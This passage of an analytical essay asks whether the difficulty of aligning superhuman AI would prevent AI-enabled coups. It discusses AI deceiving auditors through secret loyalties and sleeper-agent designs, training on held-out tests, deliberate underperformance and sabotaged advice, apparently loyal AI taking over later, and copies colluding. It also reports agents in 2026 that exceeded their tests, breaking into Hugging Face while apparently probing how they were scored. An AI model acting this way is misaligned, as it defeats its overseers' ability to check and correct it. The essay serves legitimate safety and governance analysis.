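The claim about parity is most convincing for rival developers and great powers. It is weaker for courts and legislatures, which may still be using last year's AI when several companies have this year's. Even if it held for all of them, a power grab would not necessarily require a superhuman lead, because a president who commands an obedient robot army would not need any lead to seize power.

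In 2025 Forethought wrote that all three of its risk factors required AI much more advanced than the AI of the time, and that two of them also required armies or governments to be using it. But Davidson told AXRP that a president whose army used such AI wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice, because the strategy would be obvious. This makes a plot easier to carry out with near-human-level AI. Davidson expects strategic planning to develop later than programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically.

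Outsiders might not need a lead either. One reader of Forethought's report was as worried about hackers as about company leaders. A hacker could impersonate a trusted employee or secretly change the code that trains a model, and the company's AI would then serve the hacker. The reader accepted that the risk depends on whether hacking turns out to be easier than defending against it.

A more careful version of the argument would be that a power grab needs either a superhuman lead or control of AI that a state already relies on. The difficulty of aligning superhuman AI could then prevent only the power grabs that need a superhuman lead. How many it prevented would depend on how quickly armies and ministries automated their work.

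### Whether numbers can replace quality

Large numbers of human-level AI systems might also achieve what a smaller number of superhuman ones could. Forethought counts AI as surpassing the best experts if it does better work for the same amount of computation, so efficiency counts as well as skill. It expects such systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. At $18 an hour, a billion dollars would buy as many robot hours as about 28,000 full-time employees work in a year, and at $1 an hour it would match the hours of 500,000.

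Rivals that could run as many copies would cancel this advantage, but Chinese developers could not run that many, because they have perhaps a sixteenth of the leading American companies' computing power. An American company might therefore win a contest where having more copies helps, even without a superhuman system.

"Superhuman" can describe the ability of one system or the combined work of many copies. An actor's power depends on the combined work, but the usual worry about alignment is that one system becomes clever enough to fool the people who check it. A developer with a billion copies of a human-level model could have superhuman power while its experts could still understand what any one copy was doing. It would gain that power before facing the hardest part of the alignment problem. But people could read only a tiny fraction of what the copies did, and the copies might collude.

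A lead in superhuman AI is also less likely if AI improves gradually. Finnveden, a Redwood Research analyst who co-wrote the coup report, argued for gradual improvement in reply to someone who thought superintelligence might take little extra work once a new, brain-like kind of AI first looked impressive. Evolution produced the human brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful, so he expects a weaker version of any such AI to come first. Rivals would then have time to notice and copy it. He added that one of the changes could still provide most of the benefit, so his argument does not rule out a sudden jump.

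### How hard superhuman AI is to align

The main reason to expect trouble from misaligned AI is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goals differed slightly from what its developers intended would often achieve them better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AI systems that do not prioritise gaining power will probably lose influence to those that do. It also quotes a 2023 review by Hadshar, who found it "hard to be extremely confident" that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none. The argument about power grabs needs more confidence than that, because it assumes the difficulty of alignment will stop plotters.

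To escape control, AI systems would need both dangerous capabilities and a tendency to use them against people's intentions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

Some researchers expect methods that work on today's models to keep working. One hope is that people and weaker AI systems can together supervise a stronger one, which could then help supervise the next. In one experiment, people with little expertise successfully used AI assistants to supervise a stronger misaligned model. Finnveden thought this probably worked because people and AI were good at different things, an advantage that would disappear once AI was better at everything. He also suspected that the assistants might have learned to answer correctly by imitating the human experts in their training data, which contains no superhuman experts to imitate. AI systems with more computing power than the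 system they check could supervise it instead, but he thought the experiment provided little evidence about whether this would work.

Better AI may also help researchers solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument on behalf of supporters of a race. Alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, and sufficiently capable AI could do some of the research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human level and use it to align stronger systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and press reports said the team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised.

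If automated research made alignment much easier, a plotter with near-human-level AI could use it to produce loyal superhuman AI. But alignment would still take time, so a plotter with a modest lead would find it hard to do the work carefully and stay ahead. A company that was four months ahead and spent three of them on alignment would have only one month of its lead left, unless its rivals slowed down too.

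### The behaviour of models in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that AI becomes hard to control well before it is superhuman. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hundreds of copies of the agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, including deception and doubts about whether the model would stay within its authority.

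These incidents support the view that alignment is hard, and they also pose a problem for anyone who wants to seize power with near-human-level AI. A secret plot could fail if an agent attacked a target nobody had chosen and alerted investigators. But exceeding instructions to complete a task is different from working against the person who set it. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. An agent that ignores rules to get a result might suit a plotter who wants them ignored.

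Companies can report only the failures they notice, so the incidents provide little evidence about models that might be hiding their aims successfully. The incidents do show that developers sometimes catch problems and delay a release. Someone plotting inside a company would have to be willing to ignore the same warnings.

People may also make AI uncontrollable on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions malicious motives and the belief that humans should have less control over AI. Some people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how common these motives are.

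### Loyalty to plotters may come before scheming

Plotters might not have to solve the alignment problem in its hardest form. Davidson strongly expects that companies will be able to give AI a secret loyalty before AI can scheme, meaning hide goals of its own. He told AXRP that a scheming model has to work out alone, and at the first attempt, what tests it faces, how to pass them and when to act, while a company could have a million capable AI systems study those questions and train the model to pass. Forethought says researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

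The company could also keep its best tests out of the training. Its model would then fool outside auditors, because it had practised on their tests or because their methods were less advanced, but the private tests might still reveal any goals the model had of its own. During this period, plotters could have AI that deceived everyone except them.

This is a serious weakness in the argument, because the plotters would need only enough alignment for the AI available at that time. They would still have to get the AI into the army, and they would face the question of loyalty again with each new generation. If they seized power with moderately advanced AI and then handed control to much better systems, they might lose it later, but they could instead stop development once they had won.

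### Coups with AI that only seems loyal

The premise about loyalty holds only if a coup must last to count as successful. Davidson thinks AI that only seemed loyal could still put a president in power before taking over itself. Courts and voters would lose their power whether or not the AI later took over. Better alignment would affect who governed afterwards more than whether the coup took place.

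A president who knew that the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army. Filan, the interviewer, hoped that fear of misalignment would also deter company leaders from attempting a coup. An executive whose AI could fool every auditor should wonder whether it was fooling the executive too. Filan thought that even a 5% chance of this should discourage someone with a comfortable life, since a coup could hasten a catastrophe.

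Davidson replied that a company about to release a model would already have accepted some risk that the model was misaligned. Training it to be secretly loyal would teach it to deceive, but would not obviously make it less loyal to the company. Filan pointed out that plotters would also have to spread their AI more widely than they otherwise would. Davidson had not thought of this and agreed it offered some hope, because plotters would need to get their AI into the army before rival companies supplied much of the army. But he expects companies to deploy their AI almost everywhere anyway, so a coup would add little to the risk they already take. Fear of misalignment would therefore deter careful executives more than reckless ones.

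A disloyal AI might betray the plotters before the coup is over. Finnveden notes that AI systems could deliberately perform badly, and that this is hardest to prevent when people cannot recognise good work, when training requires many examples, or when few examples exist. Planning a coup seems to meet all three conditions, though Finnveden was writing about AI tasks in general. A misaligned adviser could recommend a plan that was bound to fail, or one that left the AI in control of the weapons.

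Even loyal AI might not keep the leader in charge forever, because decisions could gradually pass to the AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. A dictator who had replaced all human officials with AI would depend on it for nearly all information about the country.

### Whether a successful coup would show that alignment worked

One reader of Forethought's report doubted that preventing coups deserved much effort. The reader wrote that a human takeover might be the best outcome available if it is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and ends the race that makes AI takeover likely. Another reader argued that if a human takeover destroyed 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed almost all of it, making a human takeover more likely would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeded 10%.

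The calculation assumes that human takeovers replace AI takeovers and good outcomes in equal proportion. Finnveden thought they would mostly replace good outcomes. Anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI with power and cannot easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI handed power to the coup's leader, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Suppose the overall chance of an AI takeover was 30%, but only 3% in the cases where AI was loyal enough to hand over power. In those cases, a coup would cause a loss of 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 3%.

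Another participant doubted that a coup would be such good news. It would end competition within one country but not between countries. If misaligned AI had found it convenient to take over the United States through a human leader, it might keep using that leader while it gathered more power. The coup would also show that the world had neglected a danger almost nobody wanted. Some of the precautions against a coup, such as better security and alignment audits, also protect against misaligned AI, so a society that failed to take them had probably neglected alignment too.

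Finnveden answered that AI capable of enabling a coup might soon be able to end the international race if the country had a big lead, though he accepted that this would not work if the race was very close. He also accepted that it would be hard to classify a case where AI kept a leader in place only for convenience, since it could be called either a human or an AI takeover. His argument works only if such cases count as AI takeovers.

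How much evidence a coup provides that its AI was aligned depends on how misaligned AI would behave. Suppose the AI had a 50% chance of being loyal before the coup, and that loyal AI always leaves the coup's leader in charge. If misaligned AI did so only one time in ten, finding the leader still in charge a month later would raise the chance of loyalty to 91%. If misaligned AI did so eight times in ten, the chance would rise only to 56%. How long the leader stays in charge is therefore better evidence of alignment than the coup's success. A coup that relied on near-human-level AI and many human helpers would be even weaker evidence about whether anyone could align superhuman AI.

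### An illustrative sum

Simple arithmetic can show how much depends on the near-human route. The figures here are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Let *a* be the chance of a successful power grab that needs only near-human-level AI. Let *b* be the chance that someone attempts a grab with superhuman AI that would succeed if the AI were loyal, and *c* the chance that alignment holds. If the two routes do not overlap, the chance of a lasting human-led power grab is:

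*a* + *b* × *c*

| Near-human route (*a*) | Superhuman attempts (*b*) | Chance that alignment holds (*c*) | Lasting human-led power grab | Superhuman attempts with disloyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| None | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

If there is no near-human route, reducing the chance of alignment from 50% to 10% removes four-fifths of the danger from human plotters. With a near-human route of 2%, the same reduction removes just over half, and most of the remaining danger comes from that route.

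Bad alignment does not stop people from attempting coups, however. In the last column, failed attempts rise from 5% to 9%, and some or all of these could end in an AI takeover. If half of the disloyal systems hid their disloyalty until the coup was over, the chance of at least a temporary human-led seizure, including by the near-human route, would fall only from 9.5% to 7.5%.

*b* might also change with *c*, since fewer people would attempt a coup if everyone knew that alignment was unreliable. If attempts fell from 10% to 4% when the chance of alignment was 10%, lasting power grabs would fall to 2.4% and failures to 3.6%. Undiscovered misalignment would not deter anyone, so it is more dangerous than misalignment that people know about.

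Whether better alignment reduces total harm depends on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. The next table includes the near-human route and assumes that every failure ends in an AI takeover. Harm is scored so that a 100% chance of AI takeover counts as 100.

| Harm of a human takeover compared with an AI takeover | Expected harm if alignment holds 50% of the time | Expected harm if alignment holds 10% of the time |
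|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Equally bad | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as bad | 19 | 15 |

Better alignment looks harmful only in the last row of the table, which leaves out AI takeovers that happen without a coup. Better alignment would make those less likely too. But some people take the last row seriously. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view in its title, arguing that people can be vengeful or sadistic, while today's AI systems are cooperative and kind because of the data companies train them on. This assumes that much more powerful models will have similar values, which people who expect alignment to be hard would dispute.

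### Preventing misalignment or preventing misuse

Someone who accepts all four premises should put alignment first, because AI takeover is then the nearer danger. Failing to align AI risks the disempowerment of humanity, but succeeding would create the danger of people misusing obedient AI, and could give a few of them the means to dominate everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls this the AGI alignment dilemma, and argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Safeguards against coups would therefore have to be ready by the time alignment worked. Davidson thinks that solving alignment would make coups much more likely mainly if everyone knew it had been solved, because many plotters would wrongly trust their AI even if it were unsolved.

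People who believe in a near-human route have more reason to act against misuse now, because reducing *a* helps however alignment turns out. In the example, halving *a* prevents one percentage point of power grabs. If alignment holds only 10% of the time, halving *b* prevents half a point of power grabs and 4.5 points of attempts with disloyal AI, so stopping people from trying to seize power with superhuman AI would mostly prevent AI takeovers. People who expect alignment to be easy should worry most about misuse, since every capable plotter would have loyal AI.

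Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are perhaps the second most important danger from AI, after AI takeover. He thinks additional effort on coups would do more good because so few people work on them.

Many precautions address both dangers, which makes the choice less stark. One reply in the discussion of Forethought's report listed alignment audits, protection of model weights against tampering, and clear rules for military and government AI. Measures that stop employees from planting secret loyalties would also make it harder for misaligned AI to pass its goals on to the next generation. The reply added that people attempting a coup would make an AI takeover easier by training AI to pass audits dishonestly, deploying it without proper safeguards and following plans that they did not fully understand. Misaligned AI could also offer ambitious people help in return for influence, and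 strong limits on human power-seeking would make that harder.

Some measures reduce one risk but increase the other. The same reply includes a guess that a single national AI project would make human takeover more likely and takeover by misaligned AI less likely. Greater transparency about capabilities probably reduces both risks, but someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might see it as an obstacle. Finnveden thinks anyone who considers human takeover much less bad than AI takeover should check how each measure affects the risk of AI takeover before supporting it.

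The kind of alignment also matters, because AI that does whatever its operator wants would help someone plotting to seize power, while AI with commitments of its own might refuse. One reader worried that if AI had fixed values and they turned out to be bad, the mistake couldn't be undone, and preferred AI that people could still correct. Another replied that training a model to refuse to help with a bomb or a coup already gives it some values, and that smarter models would need deeper values to resist manipulation.

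A more immediate question, raised by a reader, is why companies need to train models that help with anything and never refuse. One answer was that companies could use helpful models that still refuse some requests, remove the refusals only for particular safety tests, and delete those versions afterwards. This would leave plotters inside a company with fewer obedient models to misuse, without requiring anyone to settle what values a superhuman AI should have.
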